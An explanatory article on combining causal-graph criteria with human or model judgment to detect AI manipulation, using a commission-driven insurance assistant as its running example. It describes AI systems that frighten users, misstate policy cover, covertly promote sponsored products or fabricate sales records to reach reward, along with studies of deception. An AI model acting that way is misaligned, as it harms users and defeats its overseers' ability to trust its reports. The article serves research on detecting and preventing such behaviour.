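# Combining causal constraints with learned judgment to keep AI systems from manipulating people

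## What is a hybrid test for manipulation, and why would anyone want one?

A hybrid test for manipulation is a two-part procedure for deciding whether an AI system's influence on a person is acceptable. The first part, the causal screen, is a rule stated over a graph of causes and effects. It allows some cases, blocks others and passes those it cannot settle to the second part, the judge. The judge may be a person, or a model trained or prompted to imitate human verdicts. Manipulation here means influence on someone's beliefs, wishes or choices that is wrong in how it works, for instance because it gets around the person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, which is a large part of the reason the test has two parts.

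### An insurance adviser on commission

Suppose an assistant advises a user on car insurance and earns a reward whenever the user buys a policy. Existing services come close to this. Insurify, an American comparison site with an app inside ChatGPT, discloses that it earns an agent commission only if the customer buys a policy based on its quotes. *Naked puts car insurance quotes inside ChatGPT* (Moodley, 2026) reports that the South African insurer Naked shows a final quote in the chat that the customer can accept. In those cases the money goes to a company. The example supposes that the developer also trains the assistant on its sales.

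Training of that kind can make a model misrepresent things more often, even if no one intends it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models on the choices of simulated customers who compared rival sales pitches. When one of them, a Llama model, was also trained to predict the customers' thoughts, its pitches beat those of the untrained model in about 56% of comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The rise is small in absolute terms, but the training signal contained only the customers' preferences.

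The insurance assistant's message can reach its reward by three routes. It can give the user accurate information, say that their present policy excludes flood damage, so that the user's belief changes and the user buys. It can alarm the user, with a story about a ruined family or a deadline that does not exist, and the user buys in a hurry. Or it can go for the record of the user's decision: a question worded so that any reply counts as acceptance or, where the assistant operates the sales system, an entry for a purchase that never happened. As chains of cause and effect, the routes look like this:

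```
message → belief about cover → choice → sales record → reward
message → fear or urgency    → choice → sales record → reward
message → sales record → reward
```

Together, the three lines form a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions for this kind of graph. Arrows run from cause to effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. The message is a decision node, where the system acts. The reward is a utility node (here, a reward node), which the system is trained to maximize and which has no outgoing arrows. Everything else, such as the user's belief, is a structure node. An arrow into a decision node, for example from the user's stated needs to the message, marks information that the system has when it acts. A directed path is a chain of arrows followed from tail to head, so each line above is a directed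 path from the decision to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues give an example similar to the insurance case. A recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. This worry has some experimental support. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users early on because it could then cater more reliably to their polarised views.

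The graph shows which variables the system could gain from influencing. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its reward, and a graph allows for such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. In the insurance graph, such a path runs through the user's fear, but also through the user's belief about cover, the choice and the record. A rule against every such incentive would therefore forbid informing the user as well as frightening them, so a usable rule has to distinguish among paths. The arrows also don't distinguish true statements from false ones, since a lie about flood damage follows the same path as an accurate statement.

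### What people take manipulation to be

Distinguishing among paths requires some idea of what makes influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes several rival accounts and gives counterexamples to each.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, this account excludes nearly everything people call manipulation, since even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has deliberated. If it is broadened to cover any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview also count as manipulation.

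Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition works well for misdirection and framing effects but poorly for nagging, because a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing.

The trickery account broadens the idea of deception. It defines manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear, or a fixation on something that hardly matters to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this definition. But peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to need a trick, so the account has trouble explaining why they count as manipulation.

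The pressure account explains those cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, and give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Most writers who appeal to pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Robert Noggle instead proposes that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has any set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and argues that cases resemble the paradigms to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Cohen's view is similar to what philosophers call shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative concept covers share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative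 terms.

These differences matter for the insurance assistant. Suppose it dwells on a rare kind of accident until the user is frightened enough to buy. The Encyclopedia lists heightening a fear among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. On the trickery view, the verdict depends on whether the fear is out of proportion to the risk. On the hidden-influence view, it depends on whether the user could easily notice the technique, and on the pressure view, on whether the message made refusing burdensome. The strict version of the bypassing account would probably clear the assistant, since the user thought about the accident before deciding. Everyone will condemn the invented sales entry, but "fraud" is a better word for it than "manipulation" because it does not influence the user at all.

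### Four axes and little agreement

AI researchers have mostly tried to break manipulation into measurable parts. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They also explain the difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. But it may never discover the manipulation that would raise its reward, and a system without such an incentive may still manipulate people, for instance because it learned to imitate manipulative writing in its training text. Intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accident. A system has intent, in this sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. There is no agreed way to measure intent, and several proposed tests need the system's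 model of the world, which is implicit and hard to access in a language model.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. The nagging teenager is a problem for this view too. They leave open what the person has to be unaware of, which could be the technique, the training process or the mere presence of an AI system. Asking people whether they were aware doesn't easily settle the matter, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself can prompt a yes.

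Judging whether a system harmed someone requires comparing how the person fared with how they would otherwise have fared, and choosing that comparison involves value judgments. People's preferences change without any AI system, and many of the changes a system causes are good. Some researchers have avoided the issue by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, a tutoring program that picks exercises to change what its students believe about mathematics would be manipulative.

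A hybrid test tries to use an explicit rule for the axes that suit one and judgment for the rest. Of the four axes, incentive and intent suit a rule, because one can read an incentive off a causal graph and some definitions of intent build on incentives. Covertness and harm require someone to look at the case, or at least to decide beforehand what counts.

Published working definitions do not agree either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with persuasion by evidence that survives the person's scrutiny. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) includes a rubric for judging messages in a simulated market, which lists artificial urgency and guilt-tripping under manipulation but puts specific false claims in a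 separate category, deception. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. A false statement about flood cover is therefore manipulation under their definition but deception under the rubric, even if both sets of judges read the message in the same way. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) first classifies an influence as manipulation or not and only then judges whether it is wrong, which allows for manipulation that benefits the user. A test that has to block messages or let them through must also determine whether the influence is wrong.

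Researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This disagreement makes it hard to monitor a system's outputs for manipulation. Measures that limit manipulation are also likely to make systems less useful in education, emotional support and commerce, where products are often meant to influence people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish manipulation in AI agents from helpful support and legitimate persuasion.

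### The case for combining

A causal criterion has the advantage of being explicit. Anyone can inspect the insurance graph, object to an arrow or propose a missing one, and its rule will treat identical cases identically. The criterion can also work without anybody spotting bad behaviour. The developer knows that the assistant earns its reward from sales, and can draw the path through the user's fear before reading any conversations.

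People are bad at noticing when a chatbot steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the fifth expected by chance. With a chat assistant told to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of those participants reported noticing any bias. When the assistant was also told to hide its intent, the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, and the share who noticed bias fell to 14.6%. An explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to what people chose. A trained reviewer with a transcript might do better than these shoppers, who were in mid-conversation, but the experiment does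 show that a lack of complaints from users is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

However, causal criteria are coarse. The insurance graph has a single node for fear, whether the fear is justified or absurd, and a user whose house stands on a flood plain perhaps should be a little afraid. One could add nodes, but somebody would have to decide where justified fear ends, and the graph doesn't show where that is. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to draw the graph for a real training set-up, and that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences, on which the nodes depend, may not be clear.

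Judgment has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A person who reads the conversation can see that the deadline was invented, or that the user had asked for a blunt account of the worst that could happen, without anyone having to foresee these details and write them into a rule. But judges disagree with one another, as the conflicting rubrics suggest, and they can be gamed. A system trained to win approval favours whatever wins it, including messages that mislead the judge. Carroll and colleagues cite the suggestion that language models sound authoritative even when wrong because an authoritative tone persuaded the people who rated them. Bengio and colleagues also report that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

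A hybrid test is attractive because it uses a rule where a rule is good enough and learned judgment for the rest. Ideally, the two parts would fail on different cases, but they may not, since a developer who overlooks a kind of influence when drawing the causal graph may well overlook it again when writing instructions for the judge.

### Four arrangements

No standard system of this kind exists. The four arrangements described here are reconstructions from published parts, which researchers often developed for other problems, such as discrimination in admissions or programs that cheat on their tests.

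**The screen blocks clear wrongs.** The developer marks certain paths as forbidden, the screen stops any action whose reward comes through one of them, and the judge reviews everything else. In the insurance case, the obvious candidate is the path that runs from the message to the sales record without passing through the user's choice. The developer can forbid this path without a theory of manipulation. However, the judge's workload hardly shrinks, because both the informative and the frightening messages still need review. The screen can also cause wrongful blocks (legitimate cases that the test stops). For example, if a user asks the assistant to correct a wrong entry in the sales record, the screen may block the correction because it acts directly on the record.

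**The screen exempts clearly innocent cases.** Here the screen allows a case without review when the system has nothing to gain from influencing the user's state of mind, as with an assistant that earns a flat fee per conversation, whatever the user decides and however long the user stays. The idea comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), who in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* train agents to ignore any reward that arrives through "delicate state", a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They say that removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. A flat-fee assistant that picked up its style from sales copy could still frighten people without gaining anything, and exempting it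 would be a false clearance, a manipulative case that the test allows.

**People first decide which paths are legitimate**, and the graph then applies their decision to every case. This approach is modelled on research on fairness. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes path-specific fairness as a way to formalise the idea that a sensitive attribute, such as race, may acceptably affect a decision along some paths and not along others. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) works through an example in which the attribute affects the outcome unfairly, both directly and through one intermediate variable. Some later links in that example are unobjectionable in themselves and carry unfairness only because of what happened upstream. Similarly, in the insurance graph, nothing is wrong with the arrow from the user's choice to the sales record, yet it transmits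 the effect of an induced panic. People therefore have to label whole paths. This lets them take their time judging a few kinds of influence instead of thousands of messages. The drawback is that the user on the flood plain gets the same treatment as everyone else, unless a judge also reviews the cases in which a label fits badly.

**A causal restriction shapes training and judgment supplies the reward.** This is a hybrid test only in an extended sense, because nobody sorts finished messages. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on an overseer's opinion of each step and keeps the later results of that step out of the reward. For the insurance assistant, a reviewer would score every message on how well it seems likely to serve the user, and the eventual sale would not affect the reward. Training would then no longer favour an early message that unsettles the user to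 make a later sale easier, even if no reviewer could have recognised the plan. However, a message that makes a poor recommendation look helpful to the reviewer would still earn a good score.

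## How does a causal criterion pick out clear cases?

Some of the causal criteria that researchers have proposed apply to a training set-up, and test whether the system would gain reward from influencing some part of a person's mind. Others apply to a single act, such as a false statement to one user. A less developed proposal tests whether an influence reached the person through the senses or in some other way. Judging a training set-up covers every message the system sends afterwards, whereas somebody has to judge acts one at a time.

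### What the system could gain

The instrumental control incentive is a criterion applied to a training set-up. Let D be the system's decision, U its total reward and X some variable in the causal graph, such as the user's fear. X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. U_{X_d} is the total reward the system would get if it made its actual decision but X took the value X_d.

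Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define a control incentive over X with these quantities. It exists if, for every optimal policy, one can find a context of non-zero probability and an alternative decision d such that

```
E[ U_{X_d} | context ]  ≠  E[ U | context ]
```

Here E is the expected value, a policy assigns a decision to each context, and the context is the information available to the system at the time of the decision. Everitt and colleagues use the same condition for the instrumental control incentive.

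Suppose the insurance assistant can send only two messages: a bare quote, which sells insurance to 20% of users, or a frightening story, which sells it to 35%. The optimal policy is to tell the story. If the story works only through fear, then telling it while holding the user's fear at the level the bare quote would have produced brings sales back to 20%. The two sides of the formula differ, so the assistant has a control incentive over fear.

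*Incentives from a causal perspective* describes control incentives as covering what an agent is "both able and willing to control". In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who cares about students' test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive over illness because they cannot influence who falls ill. Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive over any variable it would gain from setting at will. A chess program therefore always had an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even though it cannot make the opponent resign.

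The graphical rule, which follows from the definition, checks for a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. If no path exists, no choice of numbers for the graph can produce an incentive. If one does exist, at least one choice of numbers produces an incentive, but others may not, for instance if the users in question never buy out of fear. The rule can therefore show that there is no incentive to influence a variable, provided the graph has all its arrows, but it can't show that a particular system has such an incentive. For example, it rules out an incentive for the flat-fee assistant without anyone estimating how users react to frightening stories.

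The definition also does not cover accidental influence. If a system changes people's wishes while pursuing something else, and gains nothing from the change, it has no control incentive over those wishes. For this reason, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader and more conservative notion of incentive.

### Delicate state

When an assistant earns a commission, a causal path runs from its actions through the user's fear to its reward. The usual remedy would be to change the reward so that it penalizes sales that rest on excessive fear. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world subtle if nobody knows how to write such a reward for it. Delicate state is subtle and also manipulable, which means that deliberate action can harm it.

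Subtlety can have several sources. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, as with political opinions, or the designers may not be trusted to write one down. A reward can also be unenforceable because the delicate part is the mechanism that delivers it, and a system that has altered that mechanism will not be punished for doing so. The sales record in the insurance example is close to this case. The law may forbid a reward, as when a trading system would profit from moving a market price. Or the designers may want a division of labour, much as a legal system may tell judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

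A user's fear is subtle mainly because there is no agreed right amount of it. Someone still has to decide that fear counts as delicate and that, for example, the user's knowledge of their own policy does not. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. A hybrid test therefore requires human judgment before the screen is applied to any case.

### Deriving the path-specific objective

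Once the designers have drawn up the list, they can train the system on an objective that gives it no credit for effects that pass through delicate state. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which measure how much of a cause's effect travels along chosen paths. Z denotes the delicate state and S denotes the rest, which Farquhar and colleagues call robust. Scoring a candidate action a takes four steps.

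1. Choose a default action ā, such as sending a bare quote.
2. Work out how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. Call this course Z_ā.
3. Hold the delicate state to that course in the calculation, whatever the candidate action would really do to it.
4. Compute the reward that the candidate action would bring, with Z held in this way and everything else responding normally.

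As a formula:

```
score(a) = U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)
```

The second term is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out does not change which action comes first.

Conversations have many steps, which complicates the calculation. The designers have to assume some policy for the system's later actions. They also have to cut the arrows into the delicate state from both the actions and the robust state, since an action could otherwise affect the delicate state through the robust state. For example, a message might keep the user talking past midnight, and a tired user might be easier to alarm.

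A system that is optimal for the path-specific objective is also optimal for ordinary reward in the graph with those arrows removed, so we can read its incentives from that trimmed graph. The trimmed graph has no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so by the graphical rule, the system provably has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

The trimming happens only in the calculation, so a real user's fear still responds to a real message, and the system may still change it as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. A designer could remove it by restricting what the system can do to people, or perhaps by heavily penalising influence. With path-specific objectives, the designer hides it by optimising the system with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of the user's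 state. A penalty on any change in a user's preferences would give the system an incentive to stop the user from developing new interests, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to push the preferences in any direction or to hold them still.

This calculation is hard to carry out because, except for effects over a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantities it requires. For example, the length of the conversation might affect the sale directly, which the objective should count, and also through the user's fear, which it should not. The formula requires the conversation to have its actual length along the first route and its default length along the second, but a real conversation has only one length. Farquhar and colleagues therefore either approximate the score or compute it in simulation, where they can assume what an experiment cannot show.

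### Three baselines

Steps one and two leave open where the course of the delicate state comes from. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources.

The **policy baseline** is the most principled. The designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would evolve if the system followed it. For the insurance assistant, the trusted policy could be a script that only answers questions and reads out quotes. The simulation has to predict how worried a user would be after ten minutes with the script, so it needs a good model of users.

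With a **state baseline**, the designers supply a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself, instead of using a hypothetical policy. For example, people comparing insurance may tend to grow slightly more worried as they read about accidents. If the designers know roughly how much, they can include that increase in the rule.

A **fixed baseline** sets the delicate state to its present value. The assistant would get no credit for any fear above the level the user arrived with. This baseline requires the least knowledge, but it suits only cases where the designers can record the starting value and expect it to change little.

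All three remove the incentive, provided that the value the designers fill in does not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If they filled in the value that the system's own conduct produces, the result would be ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues ran only one realistic comparison, on a simulated recommender. The policy baseline did marginally better than the other two, and each of the three added less than 15% to the training time.

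Several older proposals are special cases. One was to learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it and reward a recommender according to the frozen copy, which serves as a fixed baseline.

### Ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the ice cream is worth only 1 on arrival. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

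| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and its calculation fixes that position at a baseline of "on the path". The short way is therefore worth nothing in the calculation, even after barging. The long way is worth 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1.

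The lower score is the desired result. The game's reward counts ice cream but not the person, which is why the person's position is called delicate, so the 9-point difference is what the ordinary agent gained by using the person as a means. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues also score both agents on the reward the designers would have written had they known how, which includes a penalty of 11 for barging. Under this reward, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1. The researchers could have trained on the penalty directly in a game this simple, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can say what the penalty should be.

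In a variation of the game, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river without having planned to. It then takes the short way on purpose, because the person's present position is the river and the path is free. Its average reward rises to 1.43, and its average on the corrected scale is 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues think this behavior is often desirable, because the agent adapts to changes that it had no reason to cause. But the objective would not lead the agent to pull the person out, even if the game offered that action. Similarly, an insurance assistant with this kind of objective would have no reason to frighten a calm user, but if a user were already frightened, that part of its training would give it no reason to help them calm down.

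### The insurance assistant under a path-specific objective

Invented numbers illustrate how the objective affects the three routes in the insurance example. The assistant can choose among five actions, the default is the bare quote, and each recorded sale is worth 1. The entries are expected rewards. For simplicity, the statements about flood cover influence the user only by changing their belief, and the story does so only by causing fear.

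| Action | Ordinary reward | Fear held at default | Also no credit for direct effects on the record | Belief held as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare quote | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True statement that the present policy excludes floods | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| False statement that it excludes floods | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Frightening story | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Entry for a sale that never happened | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

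Ordinary training favours the invented entry or, if that is impossible, the frightening story. Once the designers hold fear at its default, the story earns no more reward than the bare quote. This does not affect the invented entry, which does not work through fear, so the designers must also cut the direct arrow from the message to the record. With both changes, the assistant earns the most reward by informing the user.

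The assistant is also rewarded for misinforming the user, because a false statement acts through the user's belief just as a true one does. Holding that belief at its default as well removes the reward for lying, but then every action earns 0.20 and the assistant learns nothing from sales. To train the assistant to inform people, a developer must let it earn reward by changing the user's belief, and use a judge or some other criterion to check whether its statements are true.

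The objective also has a drawback that the numbers don't show. An accurate warning to someone on a flood plain will probably both inform and worry them. The objective counts only the first effect, so it undervalues the warning compared with an equally accurate remark that worries nobody.

The objective removes the reward for frightening people but doesn't block any messages. After such training, a screen can therefore safely exempt the fear route only if fear is stable in the sense of the previous section.

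### Deception as a property of an act

A criterion for acts has to connect what the system did with why it did it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a definition of intention for this purpose. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it also guaranteed that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even if he knew that he would.

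More formally, suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. It intends the outcomes in a set Y if Y is the smallest set for which

```
E[ U under π ]  ≤  E[ U under π′, with Y as it would be under π ]
```

The full definition also restricts Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice changed the outcome. If a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, the recommender gains viewing time but does not count as intending it, since the viewing would have happened anyway.

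Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward, which is the same rule as for the control incentive. But an incentive is a property of the set-up and concerns every optimal policy, while an intention concerns the reasons for the policy the agent actually follows.

Intention alone does not pick out manipulation. In one example, a recommender can earn the same reward by showing people what they like or by showing them something addictive. It intends people to watch in both cases, just as an honest insurance adviser and a crooked one both intend to make a sale.

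Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli therefore combined intention with belief in a causal definition of deception in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T falsely believes the proposition, and
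- S does not believe it.

Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. Because this definition is based on behaviour, it can apply to a program whether or not programs have beliefs in a richer sense.

Sahbane and colleagues explain the definition with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. The commander either defends or retreats. An enemy, who wants to attack only a weak army, sees the move and decides whether to attack. The commander gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the move that suits the army, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. If a weak army retreats, the enemy can tell it is weak and attacks, so the commander gets 1 point. If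 a weak army defends, it looks strong and isn't attacked, so the commander gets 2. The commander's best policy is always to defend, and since most armies are strong, the enemy does best to attack only those that retreat.

When the army is weak, this policy meets all three conditions. The commander intends the enemy not to attack, because if the enemy were certain not to attack anyway, retreating would be better. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, and the commander knows it is weak.

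They then trained the commander in two ways. With a path-specific objective, they cut the arrow from the commander's move to the enemy's decision, and the commander learned to be honest. The other method, shielding, starts training from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a more rewarding policy, a program uses the definition to check that policy for deception in every possible situation, and training adopts it only if it passes. Shielding also produced the best honest policy.

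The methods gave different results in a second game. A sender sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and reports on it to a receiver, who must bet on the number. The sender usually profits when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more if the receiver bets on the next number up. The sender can earn only by influencing the receiver. Cutting the arrow from report to bet therefore left the sender with nothing to learn from and the receiver with no information. Shielding again found the best honest policy, because it ruled out only false reports.

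The result matches the last column of the insurance table. A criterion for acts can separate honest from dishonest influence within a route, whereas cutting the route stops both, but someone has to apply the criterion case by case. Sahbane and colleagues could check every situation because their games have only a few situations and last a single step, and because they held the target's policy fixed. They warn that checking every situation may become intractable in larger problems. The method also needs an honest policy to start from.

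### Finding out what a language model intends

To apply the definition to a chatbot, we need a way to establish its intentions and beliefs. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that checks whether the chatbot's behaviour changes when the outcome is already guaranteed. They instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana", and it steered a conversation about breakfast towards yellow fruit. It stopped when the user had already said "banana", but carried on when the user said "apple" instead. By this test, the model intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

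A developer could run the same test on the insurance assistant. Suppose it tells users an offer ends tonight. The developer reruns the conversation, but this time the user has already bought the policy. If the assistant no longer mentions the deadline, that is evidence that it originally did so to get the sale. An honest assistant might also stop talking about flood cover after the sale, so the test provides evidence only of the intention, and the developer needs separate evidence of the false belief.

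The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading of the refusal is that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In both cases, the experimenters changed more than the one outcome they meant to hold fixed.

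*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a reason not to skip this step and judge by the words alone. Imagine a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time it will trade and not admit it. The record looks like deceit, but the concealment's effect on other people played no part in producing it. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of falsehood: denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and admitting one that did not, which protects nothing. Only a preference for the profitable falsehood is evidence that a model is sensitive to what misleading people achieves. Shkolnikov's experiments with two families of open-weight models found both deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism and direct evidence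 that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

The equivalent for the insurance assistant would be to compare how often it makes different mistakes. It might tell people with flood cover that they have none, or tell people without it that they do. If it makes both mistakes about equally often, it is probably just bad at reading policies. But if nearly all its mistakes favour a sale, carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

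Applied to the routes in the example, the definition gives these results:

- It allows the accurate statement about flood cover. The assistant intends the sale, but the user believes nothing false.
- It blocks the false statement and the invented deadline, provided that the assistant does not believe them itself. An assistant that has misread the policy document deceives nobody by this definition, though the user is just as badly informed.
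- A true story about a ruined family stays open. If it leaves the user thinking that such losses are common, there may be a false belief to point to. If the user knows the odds perfectly well and buys in a panic, there is none, and the case goes to the judge.
- An invented sales entry does not deceive the user, who decides nothing. It may deceive the company, if the company pays the reward because it takes the entry for a real sale.

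Deception is thus a narrower target than manipulation, and the definition says nothing about guilt, nagging or pressure that involves no false belief.

### Crossing a person's Markov blanket

Some alignment researchers have tried to define manipulation without referring to the system's reward or intentions. They suggest that it is influence that crosses a person's Markov blanket. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is another set that separates it statistically from everything else, so someone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. For a bacterium, the blanket would be roughly the cell membrane. For a person, it would be the skin and the senses, and on some versions also how the person interprets what they see and hear.

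In the normal course of things, the surroundings affect the senses, and the senses affect the mind. An influence that reaches the mind without going through the blanket is an infiltration. One can measure it, in slightly simplified form, as

```
infiltration = I( inside, next moment ; outside, now | inside and blanket, now )
```

The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing the outside helps to predict the inside a moment later, for someone who already knows the present states of the inside and the blanket. It is zero if every outside influence must pass through the blanket first.

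The criterion is attractive because it looks objective. It would apply equally to a chatbot, a drug and a human con artist, and nobody would have to decide what is good for the person. But any information a person receives changes their brain, so it is not obvious which influences the criterion should catch. Its defenders answer that information that arrives through the senses does not cross the Markov blanket in the relevant sense, much as a bacterium takes in substances through channels it controls. They count only influence that bypasses the senses, like a substance that pierces the bacterium's membrane.

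With this answer, the definition no longer counts all communication as manipulation, but it covers very little. A true statement about flood cover, a false one and a frightening story all enter through the eyes as text on a screen, so none of them counts as manipulation if the criterion is taken literally. The invented sales entry doesn't count either, because it never enters the user at all. The literal version would cover a drug or an electrode. It has the same weakness as the strict view that manipulation bypasses reasoning.

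The criterion's defenders could move the blanket further in, so that it includes the user's critical judgment. A message that caused panic before the user could think might then count as an infiltration, while an accurate warning that the user weighed up would not. To apply this version, they would have to define a variable for critical judgment that covert influence bypasses and honest information passes through. Nobody has done this for a real person, and doing it would require most of a theory of manipulation.

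The proposal also has technical difficulties. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, but people move and change. If the variables describe small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper may jump either left or right, no single set contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. Some researchers think this is a problem only for a narrow way of drawing blankets, and would define them by statistical independence in general. The measure of infiltration also depends on which possible histories of the world one averages over, whereas a boundary is intuitively something that would hold if someone disturbed its surroundings. Testing that requires interventions as well as observed correlations. So the proposal cannot yet settle any of the routes in the insurance example that a developer would want settled.

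## Where does the causal criterion give the wrong answer?

A causal screen can allow a manipulative case (a false clearance) or stop a legitimate one (a wrongful block). Many false clearances occur because the criterion tests whether a system gains anything by changing a person, and a system can change people without gaining anything from it.

### Change without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues deal with this gap by requiring the delicate state to be stable against influence not aimed at it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, making programmers type "Delete my_repo" before they delete their work prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who means to delete the files.

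A single example of ordinary behaviour harming a state is enough to show that the state is not stable. Proving stability is harder, because some action can always harm a delicate state, and a system with no incentive to do harm may still take that action. So nobody can show that the state is safe under all behaviour, only that it is probably safe under the system's likely behaviour. Such evidence may not carry over to the next version of the system or to a more anxious user. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they add that this stability could fail if the content that most interests a user, given their present views, is also the content that radicalises them.

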